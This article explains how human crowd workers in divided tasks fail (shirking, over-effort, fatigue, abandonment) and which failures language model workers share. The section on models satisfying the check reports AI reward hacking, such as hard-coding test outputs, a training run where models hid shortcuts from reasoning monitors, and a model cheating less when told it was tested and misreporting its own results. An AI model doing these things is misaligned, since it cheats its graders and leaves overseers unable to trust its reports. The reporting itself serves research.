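# Human worker failures in crowdsourced task decomposition, and which of them model workers share

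## How a large task is divided among crowd workers, and why their failures matter

Crowdsourced task decomposition means splitting a large task into small ones, giving each to a different person hired online, and combining the results. Between 2010 and 2012, researchers in human-computer interaction built several well-known systems that did this, including Soylent, which sent editing jobs from a word processor to paid crowd workers, and CrowdForge and Turkomatic, which had crowd workers write whole texts in pieces. Later in the decade, Ought (2019), a non-profit in San Francisco, ran experiments with human participants to learn how people could hand open-ended questions, such as whether to have a certain medical procedure, to machine learning systems.

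The people in these experiments skimped on effort, got tired, misread their instructions and passed on one another's mistakes. Language models now do many of the same small jobs, so anyone who divides work among them has reason to ask which of these failures models share. Here, a worker is whoever does one piece of a divided task. A crowd worker is a person hired online to do this, and a model worker is a language model that does it.

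### Amazon Mechanical Turk

Much of the research on crowd workers took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that opened in 2005 and, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), closed permanently on September 30, 2026. It sold human labour for jobs that computers could not do, and Jeff Bezos called it "artificial artificial intelligence" (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). By Amazon's count, more than 500,000 workers had signed up (TechRepublic, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, 2026).

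A requester, the person or company with work to give out, posted it as microtasks meant to take seconds or minutes each. Amazon called each microtask a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. In Amazon's example, a requester with 10,000 images to categorise would post 10,000 microtasks, and hundreds of people might work on them at once. The requester could also have several workers do the same microtask and then compare their answers.

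Workers browsed a list of microtasks that showed each one's title, description, reward and time limit. They could preview a microtask and skip it if the pay looked too low for the effort. After a worker submitted a result, the requester approved or rejected it. Approval released the reward, and if the requester did nothing, Amazon approved the work automatically after a set time. Workers whose results were rejected lost the reward. CloudResearch's *Rejecting Workers*, a help page for researchers who recruited on the site, warns that rejection also lowered a worker's approval rating, which could exclude that person from later studies.

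The pay was low. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes relying on the site as a full-time job after an illness, and calls the work typically underpaid. Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues (2013), in *The Future of Crowd Work*, cite reports of average pay near $2 an hour. They compare payment per task to factory piecework and warn that it invites workers to game the system. A worker who spends three minutes on each 10-cent microtask makes $2 an hour, and one who spends a minute and a half makes $4. Both are paid only if the requester approves their work, but they can get approval without doing good work.

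### A three-paragraph essay

Writing an essay requires coordination between workers, unlike categorising images, where no answer depends on any other. The requester therefore has to set up a workflow, a fixed order in which microtasks go out and their results move on to the next worker. If pieces can be divided further, the workflow is a decomposition tree, with the original task at the top and the answers merging on the way back up. The worker at each point in the tree, called a node, has one of four jobs: to split, solve, merge or check.

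Suppose the requester wants three paragraphs on whether a town should close its main street to cars. One worker splits the task into three headings, for shops, traffic and air quality. Three more workers solve the parts, each writing the paragraph for one heading. A fifth merges the paragraphs by putting them in order, cutting repetition and adding transitions. A sixth checks the result against the original question and either accepts it or sends it back. If the traffic paragraph is too hard to write in one sitting, its worker can split it again, asking one person for vehicle counts and another for the experience of towns that have tried a closure.

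No worker in this tree researches and writes the whole essay, as an ordinary essayist would. The worker writing about traffic has not seen the paragraph on shops, and may assume that drivers will stay at home while the worker writing about shops assumes that they will park one street away. Only the worker who merges the paragraphs sees both, and that worker has not done the reading behind either. The checker has to judge from the finished text alone whether the vehicle counts are real.

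### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought framed factored cognition as the hypothesis that a group can solve a complex cognitive task by dividing it, and then dividing the pieces, until each subtask is self-contained and one person can solve it in about ten minutes. A subtask is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing the wider task. For example, a worker on one piece of a physics problem need not have seen the whole problem, or even know that it belongs to physics. Ought described these subtasks as "small, mostly context-free pieces" for people who do not know the big picture.

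That standard is hard to meet. The heading "traffic" fails because a stranger cannot tell which traffic or why it matters. The question "How would closing the main street of a town of 20,000 people to cars change traffic on the two parallel streets?" comes much closer, but somebody has to think of writing it that way.

In a May 2018 talk, Ought described how workers would divide a large task. Each worker opens a workspace containing one question, and can answer it, write notes on a scratchpad or ask sub-questions, which go to other workers in their own workspaces. A budget limits the size of the resulting tree of questions. Each worker stays only briefly, 15 minutes in the talk's example, and sees only the question and the answers to any sub-questions, so no one builds up knowledge that isn't in the written record. In principle, workers can carry out any algorithm this way, such as multiplying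 two large numbers by handing out smaller multiplications and adding up the results. It was not yet known whether people who each work for a few minutes could find the right steps for a problem with no known method.

Ought distinguished factored cognition from crowdsourcing in two ways. On Mechanical Turk, the requester usually divides the task beforehand, whereas factored cognition leaves this to the workers. Factored cognition workers also leave after ten minutes, while contributors to collaborative projects such as Wikipedia can spend much longer on a topic, sometimes years, and become experts in it. Ordinary microtask work therefore provides a lot of evidence about how workers solve and check tasks but much less about how they split them, and Wikipedia's success is only weak evidence that factored cognition would work.

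### People in place of models

Ought became interested in having strangers work for ten minutes each because of the problem of overseeing AI. A person who cannot judge a system's answer to a very hard question may still be able to judge each small step towards it. Ought hoped to record what people did in their workspaces, train a model to imitate it, and then use copies of the model to fill the nodes of a larger tree. If that worked, any bad outcome would have to result from a series of steps that people had endorsed. This would not guarantee safety, but Ought thought it was a better starting point than training a system on results alone. The models of 2018 could not answer general questions well enough to take part, so people filled every node.

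Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, made the general case for using people in place of machine learning systems. Their main example was debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Machine learning was then "too primitive" for debates in ordinary language, so they proposed that people play the debaters too. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* expressed the hope that researchers could apply the lessons from these human debates to machine learning.

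Irving and Askell also saw that using people in place of AI models could mislead. They built a game in which two people, one of them lying, argue before a judge over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each player may show the judge a single pixel. The honest player won most of the informal games. But a judge could spoil the test by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details quickly. An AI debater might not have this difficulty, so the honest player's wins could be due to a human weakness and provide no evidence about debate.

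The same confusion can also lead to the opposite mistake. If a tree of crowd workers produces a poor essay because three of them were hurrying to the next microtask, a researcher may give up on a method that would have worked well with workers who do not hurry. Irving and Askell worried more about false success, which is reasonable where the aim is safety. Researchers studying divided work can make either mistake, and to avoid both they need to know which failures came from the workers.

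Researchers no longer need people to stand in for models. ESSEC Metalab, a research institute at a French business school, notes that large language models now make it possible to have two AIs debate before a human judge, which was out of reach in 2019. Models also now do some of the work crowd workers did. TechRepublic links Mechanical Turk's closure to AI systems taking over some of its simple data tasks, though Amazon gave no specific reason. The human experiments are still useful as a record of where divided work broke down, as long as we can explain why it did.

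### How small errors add up

A modest error rate does great damage in a tree. Suppose the final answer is right only if all *n* nodes are right, and that each node errs independently with probability *e*. One node is right with probability 1 − *e*, and the whole tree with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

The essay on the main street has five nodes before the check. An essay of eight paragraphs has ten, because one worker splits the task, eight write and one merges. Kittur and colleagues estimate that 30% or more of submissions on Mechanical Turk may be of low quality, which gives a starting point for *e*. Low quality is not quite the same as wrong, so 0.3 is a rough figure. The other two columns represent more careful workers.

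| Nodes | *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.05 | *e* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | practically 0% | 8% | 61% |

Most requesters would be satisfied with a worker who is right 95% of the time. But a ten-node tree that needs every such worker to be right fails about 40% of the time. For the tree to succeed 90% of the time, its workers must err on only about 1% of pieces.

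These figures are too pessimistic when someone catches errors later. Suppose a checker reviews every node's output, never rejects good work and catches 80% of faults, and new workers redo each rejected piece until the checker accepts a version. With *e* at 0.3, a first attempt is good 70% of the time and faulty but accepted 6% of the time. About 8% of accepted pieces (0.06/0.76) are therefore faulty, and the ten-node tree succeeds 44% of the time instead of 2.8%. This requires a second workforce and assumes that checkers are that good. Many tasks also tolerate more faults than the formula allows. For example, an essay can still be acceptable with one dull paragraph.

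The formula overestimates success when one worker's error makes later errors more likely. A requester who measures *e* on clean, separate microtasks learns how often workers fail with good material, but workers in a tree have to use whatever the previous person left. Even a heading that is vague but not wrong can make the writer working under it more likely to stray. If the error rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each step, the chance of success over ten steps is 37%, compared with 60% if the rate stays at 5%. Kittur and colleagues observe that even well-meant contributions can introduce errors, which grow as they pass through the crowd. Ought feared that if the workers were automated, a model that acted wrongly even at a low rate could set off a whole sequence of inappropriate actions. The formula also doesn't account for how serious a failure is. A wrong vehicle count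 spoils one sentence, but a split that omits the main objection to closing the street spoils the whole essay, however well the other workers do.

### Three sources of failure

Because *e* has such a large effect, it is important to know which kinds of failure contribute to it. Suppose a worker returns two thin sentences for the traffic paragraph. The requester would see the same two sentences whatever the cause. The worker may have been tired or keen to collect the reward. The worker may have tried hard but known nothing about traffic, or thought "traffic" meant visitors to the shops' websites. Or the worker may have been able and willing, but the heading gave too little information.

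A failure can come from the worker's body and interests, from the worker's understanding and skill, or from the way someone divided the work. Kittur and colleagues collected complaints of all three kinds: workers who cheat or put in as little effort as they can, workers with too little expertise, and requesters who write unclear instructions. Many of the roughly one hundred experienced crowd workers they surveyed blamed the requesters, and one protested that too often "the job itself is badly designed or is messed up".

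Changing one thing at a time can separate the causes of failure. If a higher reward gets a fuller paragraph from the same kind of worker, lack of interest was at least part of the problem. If a better heading does so for the original reward, the problem lay at least partly in how the task was divided. The choice of participants also helps. For one series of experiments, Ought recruited people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Reading questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes still took them at least one to two hours when divided, which is hard to attribute to the low motivation of poorly paid strangers.

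Model workers by nature avoid only the failures caused by a worker's body and interests. A language model does not get sleepy or need to earn money. It can still misunderstand a question or lack the knowledge to answer it, and when a heading leaves out context, the model is missing that context just as a person would be. Kittur and colleagues compared the crowd to a network of computers in which each worker is a processor, but noted that requesters have more trouble motivating workers than programmers have with processors. A language model is like a processor in this respect, but it reads instructions in ordinary language and can misinterpret them.

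A model may show the same failure as a crowd worker even when the human cause is missing. It may also write two thin sentences about traffic, perhaps because its training favoured short answers. Higher pay might have improved the crowd worker's answer, but it would not change the model's. The test for each failure is therefore whether models share its cause. If they do, the failure carries over and the remedies that worked on people are worth trying. Otherwise, a similar fault in a model needs a separate explanation.

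## Workers who do too little or too much

Crowd workers often work well below their best. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon named this behaviour satisficing, which means stopping at the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. He did not mean it as a criticism, since searching takes time and nobody can examine every option. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys. A careful respondent has to interpret the question, search memory, form a judgement and match it to one of the available answers. A respondent who satisfices rushes or skips some of these steps, and may tick the first plausible answer or agree with any statement in the question. Krosnick expected more satisficing when questions are hard and respondents have little ability or motivation.

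### Why payment by the piece rewards haste

For a crowd worker, "good enough" means good enough for the requester to approve. If a microtask pays *r*, the worker spends *t* minutes on it, and the requester approves the result with probability *p*(*t*), the worker earns on average

*r* × *p*(*t*) / *t*

per minute. A hasty piece that takes one minute and wins approval 90% of the time brings in 0.9*r* a minute. A careful piece that takes three minutes and always wins approval brings in 0.33*r*. Care pays better only if the requester approves fewer than about a third of the hasty pieces.

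Few requesters are that strict. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 700,000 submissions on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants, and found that researchers had approved 99.7% of the ordinary ones. The formula also leaves out conscience and the damage a rejection does to a worker's rating. Many people do careful work for low pay even though it is against their financial interest.

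### The Lazy Turker and the Eager Beaver

While building *Soylent*, a word-processing system, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) posted 2,256 tasks and dealt with 8,809 workers, some of whom did too little and others too much. In one test, they asked for corrections to an error-filled paragraph about the novel *Of Mice and Men*, taken from a website of school essays. One worker added a single letter to fix a misspelled word, the only word in the paragraph that a web browser would have underlined, and submitted the result. Bernstein and colleagues named this type of worker the Lazy Turker, who does as little as it takes to get the reward.

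Their other type, the Eager Beaver, does more than the task requires and makes work for the requester. Asked to reword a phrase in the same paragraph, one worker replaced "dominant" with ten adjectives in a row, from "principal" to "critical". The sentence was no longer grammatical, and its author would have had to choose among the ten. Other Eager Beavers left comments in the document or changed its formatting.

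Bernstein and colleagues thought that both types wanted to show the requester that they had done the work. Without clear guidelines, the Lazy Turker settles for any sign of work and the Eager Beaver gives too many. They inferred this from the edits and did not test it, but it fits the way approval works. A requester can see at a glance that a worker has changed something, but has to read closely to tell whether the change is an improvement. Ten synonyms are easy to notice, and they may take less thought than one good one, because a worker can copy the list from a thesaurus but has to understand the sentence to choose from it. The Eager Beaver may therefore also be avoiding the harder work of choosing a suitable word.

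These experiments led to a rule of thumb, the 30% rule, which holds that about 30% of the results of open-ended microtasks are poor. Low effort explains only some of the poor results. Workers who were trying to help changed the novel's title to *Of Mice*, and one edit described the novel as a film. The 30% figure covers all causes, so it doesn't show how much better the work would be if everyone tried hard.

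### How Find-Fix-Verify works

Soylent's remedy was a workflow called Find-Fix-Verify, which uses one group of people to find problems, another to fix them and a third to judge the fixes. For example, Shortn, the part of Soylent that shortens text, splits the passage into paragraphs and then posts microtasks in three rounds.

In the Find round, ten workers read a paragraph, and each marks at least one phrase or sentence that is longer than it needs to be. Shortn keeps a stretch of text, called a patch, if at least 20% of the workers, here two of the ten, mark it.

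Each patch goes to five workers in the Fix round. They see it highlighted and can read the whole paragraph, but can edit only the text around the patch. Each worker writes a shorter version and votes on whether the patch could be cut entirely. If the votes favour cutting it, Shortn adds an empty rewrite to the list.

In the Verify round, five new workers see all the rewrites with the changes marked in colour. Each picks at least one rewrite with serious spelling, grammar or style problems and at least one that changes the meaning. Shortn removes a rewrite if a majority objects to it. Workers from the Fix round may not take part in Verify, so they cannot vote for their own rewrites. Finally, the writer chooses a length with a slider, and Shortn looks for the combination of remaining rewrites that comes closest to it.

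Finding and fixing errors could be a single microtask, which would be quicker and cheaper. Bernstein and colleagues separated them because a lazy worker who can choose which error to correct will choose the easiest. Hiring more workers does not help much, because ten lazy workers will mostly correct the same error, so the requester pays ten times for one edit and the harder errors stay in the text. A fixer who receives a single highlighted phrase has no easier error to choose. Separating the tasks also lets Soylent combine the results, since it can group rewrites that address the same problem.

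Giving the same microtask to several workers (redundancy) helps in the Fix round. If 30% of rewrites are bad and workers err independently, three rewrites will all be bad 2.7% of the time (0.3³), and five will all be bad 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). The patch then almost always has at least one usable rewrite, though the verifiers still have to recognise it.

Low effort does more harm in the Find round, where an error reaches the fixers only if at least two of ten finders mark it. If each finder has a 30% chance of marking a particular error, it will reach the fixers 85% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, it will reach them only 26% of the time, so the fixers usually don't see errors that nearly all finders miss.

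### What the evaluation found

Bernstein and colleagues ran Shortn on five texts of three to seven paragraphs, including a blog post, a rambling email and a dense piece of technical writing. To avoid long waits, they accepted 6 to 10 finders and 3 to 5 workers in each later round. The shortest versions were 78% to 90% of the original length. Workers typically trimmed phrases such as "are going to have to".

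The fixers produced 126 suggestions, of which 37, or 29%, were ungrammatical. The verifiers caught 19 of the 37 and missed 18. They also threw out 15 grammatical suggestions. That makes 33 wrong verdicts on 126 suggestions, or 26%. (Bernstein and colleagues print 137 as the divisor, but their result of 26.1% fits 126.)

Shortn's Verify round reduced the share of ungrammatical suggestions from 29% to about 20% (18 of the 92 that remained), but it also removed one good suggestion in six. The ten-node tree in the previous section succeeded 44% of the time with checkers who caught 80% of faults and never rejected good work. With checkers like Shortn's, it would succeed about 11% of the time. The instructions may be part of the problem, because they told each verifier to object to at least one rewrite even if all of them were fine.

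Crowdproof, Soylent's proofreader, had better results. Bernstein and colleagues marked 49 errors in five short texts and had the crowd look for them.

| | Errors | Share of all 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Microsoft Word | 15 | 30% |
| Flagged by Crowdproof | 33 | 67% |
| Flagged by either | 40 | 82% |
| Corrected by Crowdproof | 29 | 59% |

Crowdproof corrected 29 of the 33 errors it flagged, even though 28 of the 62 different corrections that workers proposed were ungrammatical. Bernstein and colleagues concluded that crowd workers are much better at verifying than at writing, but Shortn's verifiers were wrong about as often as its fixers. This difference may arise because Crowdproof's verifiers voted for the best correction and so needed to recognise only one good option, while Shortn's verifiers had to find every bad one.

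All four errors that Crowdproof flagged but failed to correct shared a patch with another error, and the workers had corrected only the more noticeable one. Find-Fix-Verify separates finding errors from fixing them to keep workers from choosing only the easy ones to fix, but this works only if each patch contains a single problem.

The evaluation of Find-Fix-Verify covered only ten short texts and did not compare it with an undivided workflow, such as having ten people each edit the whole paragraph and five others pick the best version. The results show that Find-Fix-Verify can produce usable edits, but not how much of the quality came from dividing the work and how much from hiring so many people. One 49-word paragraph took 77 workers and cost $4.76.

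### Higher pay and questions that require reading

Raising pay makes a microtask more attractive but does not reduce the advantage of hasty work over careful work, because in the formula above the reward *r* multiplies the earnings from both. This agrees with Winter Mason and Duncan Watts's 2009 finding that crowd workers did more work for higher pay, but not better work. Bernstein and colleagues paid 8 cents for finding, 5 for fixing and 4 for verifying, and shortening an average paragraph cost $1.41. At one cent for every microtask it would have cost $0.30, and they expected the work to be slower but no worse.

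Lack of interest may still be the cause of a thin answer even if a higher reward fails to improve it. The worker may keep hurrying because the higher reward has not made careful work more profitable.

To change that, a requester has to make hasty work take longer or make it less likely to pass. *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (Kittur, Chi and Suh, 2008) did this through task design. Workers rated the quality of Wikipedia articles, and in the first experiment about 60% of the responses were bad. In the second, workers also had to answer questions with checkable answers, such as how many sections the article had. The number of meaningless, wrong or copied responses fell from 102 to 7, and the ratings now correlated with those of Wikipedia administrators (*r* = 0.66). The questions were meant to make cheating take about as long as honest work, since a worker who has to look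 through the article anyway saves little time by making up the rating.

A worker can count an article's sections without thinking about its quality. The method works as long as the easiest way to answer the checkable question involves doing most of the real task. Language models have since made many such questions much easier to answer.

### Workers who pass the job to a language model

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers in about 100 words. To detect language model use, they trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study and on summaries they had generated with ChatGPT. The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as model-written, and it rated 15 (33%) at least 98% likely to be so. They also recorded keystrokes, and the classifier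 labelled none of the five summaries written without pasting as model-written. Some workers used a model even though the job paid $1 for about four minutes, or $15 an hour, which was far above the site's usual rates.

In a follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested ways to keep workers from using language models. They divided 720 workers among nine versions of the same task. They estimated that 28% of summaries came from a model when workers had no restrictions. This fell to 16% when workers were directly asked not to use one and were blocked from copying and pasting. Only asking workers to use their own words had almost no effect.

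In that study, the summaries labelled as model-written kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others. A requester who only wants good summaries may not object, but one who wants to know how people summarise has lost the data. The model-written summaries were also much more alike, which makes redundancy less useful. The 0.24% chance that five rewrites are all bad assumes that the attempts are independent. If all five fixers paste in answers from one model, the requester has paid five people for something close to a single attempt.

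More recent measurements vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, who either reported using a model or copied and pasted in ways that suggested it. They could not be certain who had used one. About 40% of the Mechanical Turk participants also came from closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

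The same worker may do too much on one question and too little on another. In Xu and Malkin's study, the flagged participants wrote a median of 31 words on an open question about data handling, compared with 12 for the others. When asked the shape of a red ball, 41% of them used more than one word, compared with 6% of the others. But only 67% of them correctly answered a multiple-choice question that tested whether they had read the instructions, compared with 91% of the others. Current models answered that question easily, so Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants used a model for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly.

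Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk did not solve the problem. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Removing one low-effort way to finish sent some workers to another, since they still had a reason to save effort.

Sehgal and colleagues matched the Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly with chat histories those people had donated, so they didn't have to guess from the text. Between December 2022 and February 2026, 68% of them used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of their submissions. Of these submissions, 64% came from 21 people. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 with a payment decision in studies that had explicitly banned AI.

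The 1% may be too low, because the histories covered only ChatGPT and most donors also used other AI services. It is still compatible with Veselovsky and colleagues' much higher figures, because summarising a paper is laborious for a person and easy for a model, while many Prolific studies ask for quick opinions that are hardly worth pasting into a chatbot. Researchers who collect free text meet the problem more often. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had crowdsourced it reported seeing model-written answers. People are most tempted to use a model for longer pieces of writing, which are the kind of task Soylent and CrowdForge gave their workers.

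### Models that satisfy the check

A language model does not work for money, so the time *t* in the formula has no direct counterpart for it. The probability of approval does have one, because developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or a program, and it can reward only what it can check. If it runs five tests on a piece of code, a program that stores the five expected outputs scores as well as one that solves the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, or taking a shortcut.

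Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that also put pressure on the reasoning the model wrote out. The run was not part of any released model. Language about shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop.

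Requesters face a similar problem: when they target the visible signs of a shortcut, the remaining shortcuts become harder to see. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that strict rules against language models can make workers less willing to admit using them, and that blocking copy and paste removes one of the best clues that they did.

Newer models take fewer shortcuts. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks built to tempt a model into cheating. It cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But on one task where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line to the prompt that identified it as a test of behaviour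 cut the rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1. In some runs Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers in its own code, and peralice at first believed it and blamed the graders. The tests were quick and tentative, but they suggest that a low rate of cheating under test may not hold in ordinary use, much as a worker may take more care over microtasks that the requester is likely to inspect.

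Researchers disagree about how much graded training causes these behaviours. Google DeepMind's interpretability team measured several safety-relevant behaviours in Gemini, including cheating on a timed coding problem. Most seemed to come from the model's initial training on text and later training on example answers, with reinforcement learning adding little. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce an Apollo Research and OpenAI result in which graded training made a model more inclined to please its grader, but did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which researchers have so far debated mostly in qualitative terms. Google's run is still good evidence that graded training can increase shortcuts, since signs of them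 rose during the run, but it does not show that all shortcuts come from graded training.

Models can also behave like the Eager Beaver. If graders tend to prefer fuller answers, training will make answers longer whether or not the extra text is useful. The long replies about the red ball look like an example, though people contributed to them. A rough measure of excess effort is how much text a model produces to reach a given result. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports tests in which Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the same overall score, but Gemini averaged 62,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task and GPT-6 Astra 27,000. Much of that may be reasoning that the user never has to read, so the problem is more cost than padded answers, whereas someone had to sort through the Eager Beaver's ten adjectives.

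Satisficing therefore carries over to models in part. Models lack the worker's wish to save time, but they can share the other cause, which is that approval depends on a check that is easier to satisfy than the task. Kittur, Chi and Suh's questions made cheating take as long as honest work, which was enough for people because they wanted to save time. Training will favour a shortcut that scores well even if it takes more steps than the honest solution, so models need a check that they cannot pass without doing the task. Giving each worker one highlighted problem should help with models too, provided that the patch contains only that problem and the grader can tell whether the worker has solved it.

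## Workers who tire, lose attention or leave

Even a conscientious worker may do worse in the fourth hour than in the first. People usually call this fatigue, a word that covers several problems that harm a divided task in different ways. Accuracy may fall slowly, which researchers measure by comparing the share of right answers early and late in the work. A worker may also lose concentration after an interruption or a switch to another kind of microtask, and then respond more slowly or make more mistakes. Some workers may leave, which researchers measure with the drop-out rate, the share of people who start a microtask or a batch and do not finish it.

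### Steady accuracy over months of work

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) found no evidence in the records of three large Mechanical Turk jobs that monotonous work wore people down and lowered the quality of their work, though the researchers had expected to find it. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's questions and answers. The jobs ran for three to nine months and produced nearly nine million pieces of work. The most active 1% of image describers completed an average of 5,455 microtasks each, which would take about 45 eight-hour days.

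Hata and colleagues followed everyone who had done at least 100 microtasks of one type, or five to seven hours of work. They measured each worker's progress as a percentage of that person's total, so the halfway point for someone who did 200 microtasks was the 100th. They counted an answer as right if it won, or agreed with, a majority vote of workers.

| Microtask | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
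|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy barely changed, and the checkers got faster, going from about 4.5 seconds per item to 3.4. The writing became slightly more repetitive. In the question-writing job, the share of two-word sequences that were unique fell from 60.7% to 54.0%, which a requester who tracks only accuracy would miss. Individual workers were also consistent. A worker's average accuracy on the first five microtasks predicted their accuracy on the last 10% with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, about half the error from assuming that every worker is average.

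These figures describe a worker's whole time on a job, which may include dozens of separate sittings. Suppose someone gets 90% right in the first two hours of every evening and 80% in the third. Their average is about 87% in both the first week and the last, so the graph is flat despite the drop each evening. The study is good evidence that people do not wear out over weeks of labelling images, but weak evidence about the third hour of an evening. Hata and colleagues also caution that they studied only labelling, and that harder work such as editing an essay may be different.

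### Whether tired workers simply stop

Accuracy may also have stayed level because workers could stop whenever they liked. Someone who stops at the first sign of tiredness leaves no record of working while tired. Hata and colleagues think this may be what happened, and they mention a US Air Force study in which airmen on long compulsory shifts got steadily worse. Weak workers dropping out along the way cannot explain why the averages stayed high, because every worker in the table counts at both the start and the end.

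Hata and colleagues then ran an experiment in which workers left rather than change how they worked, though not because they were tired. They had 1,134 people judge whether short descriptions matched images, and mixed in test questions with known answers. About half the workers risked rejection if they got less than 96% of their last 30 test questions right, and the rest only if they fell below 70%. Only some workers could see their own score.

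Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference between them. Even workers who could see that 70% was enough averaged about 94%, although they had little financial reason to be so careful. But of the 267 workers who could see both their score and the 96% requirement, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. This shows that the accuracy of submitted work can stay level while most of a group leaves. These workers left to avoid rejection, so the experiment does not prove that tired workers do the same.

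If fatigue lowers accuracy, rest should raise it. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) hired 270 workers and offered each at least an hour of one kind of microtask: rating Wikipedia articles, merging database entries or identifying the subject of an image. A third of the workers occasionally got a comic to read, and another third occasionally got a game in which they could gamble some of their earnings at fair odds. The rest had no breaks.

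The breaks affected how long people stayed. On the Wikipedia task, the regression coefficients imply that workers did about three times as many microtasks with the game as with no breaks, and about four and a half times as many with the comic. On the task of merging entries, only the comic increased the amount of work people did. On the image task, the game cut the amount of work by about half, perhaps because it distracted people from quick, easy judgements. Accuracy did not change significantly on any task.

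In *And Now for Something Completely Different*, Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) continued this work with a dice game and a serial story, which appeared about every ten minutes. According to *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, a reader's notes on the study, both diversions kept about 20% more workers on the Wikipedia task, and again accuracy did not change.

This is roughly what we would expect if bored workers leave instead of carrying on badly. The evidence is not strong, because the 2013 experiment had only 30 people in each group and could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. People are also poor judges of their own tiredness. Hata and colleagues cite research in which workers took breaks that were too short and did worse afterwards. Still, self-selection probably explains much of the difference between crowd workers and airmen. If a requester pays a large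 bonus for finishing a six-hour batch, tired workers have a reason to stay, and accuracy may not stay as steady.

### Interruptions and changes of task

Breaks also interrupt the work. According to the review of earlier work in *Chain Reactions* (Cai, Iqbal and Teevan, 2016), *The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work* (Lasecki, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015) found that inserting other microtasks or delays into a sequence can hurt performance. *Chain Reactions* tested the order of writing microtasks, from fixing punctuation to paraphrasing a sentence. Workers did easy microtasks faster when they had just done the same operation. Hard microtasks felt less demanding when the previous microtask had used the same text. Workers also started hard microtasks sooner after easier ones, but they did not finish them faster or do them better.

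Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, tested whether small tasks protect people from interruptions. They gave 110 people one of three jobs: adding up a receipt, sorting lines of text or transcribing 30 seconds of speech. Each person did the job both whole and in pieces, with and without interruptions. The interruptions were sums that appeared eight times, about ten seconds apart, and blocked the work until solved.

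People made fewer errors when tasks were split into pieces. For the receipts, the estimated error rate was about 5% when the task was split and 10% when it was whole. Adding and sorting took longer in pieces, but transcription did not. Interruptions seemed to slow people down only on whole tasks, though the evidence for this difference was weak (*p* < 0.10). Interruptions did not increase errors in either format.

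Cheng and colleagues suggest that people who did a task in pieces were often between two pieces when an interruption came, and so had less to remember. In the receipt task, people working in pieces also had to type a running total after every item, while those doing the whole task could keep it in their heads. Some of the improvement may have come from writing the total down. Each person did all the pieces of a task, so the experiment did not test handing work to a stranger.

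### Workers who leave

Platforms do not usually tell requesters about work that nobody submits. In *The Impact of Task Abandonment in Crowdsourcing*, Han, Roitero and colleagues (2021) logged every step of a job on the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight. Each task was to read eight documents and judge how relevant each was to a search topic. Workers submitted 7,067 tasks and abandoned 11,563. They left two-thirds of the abandoned tasks before making the first judgement, probably because they looked at the instructions and decided that the pay was too low for the effort. Workers spent 616 unpaid hours on tasks they abandoned.

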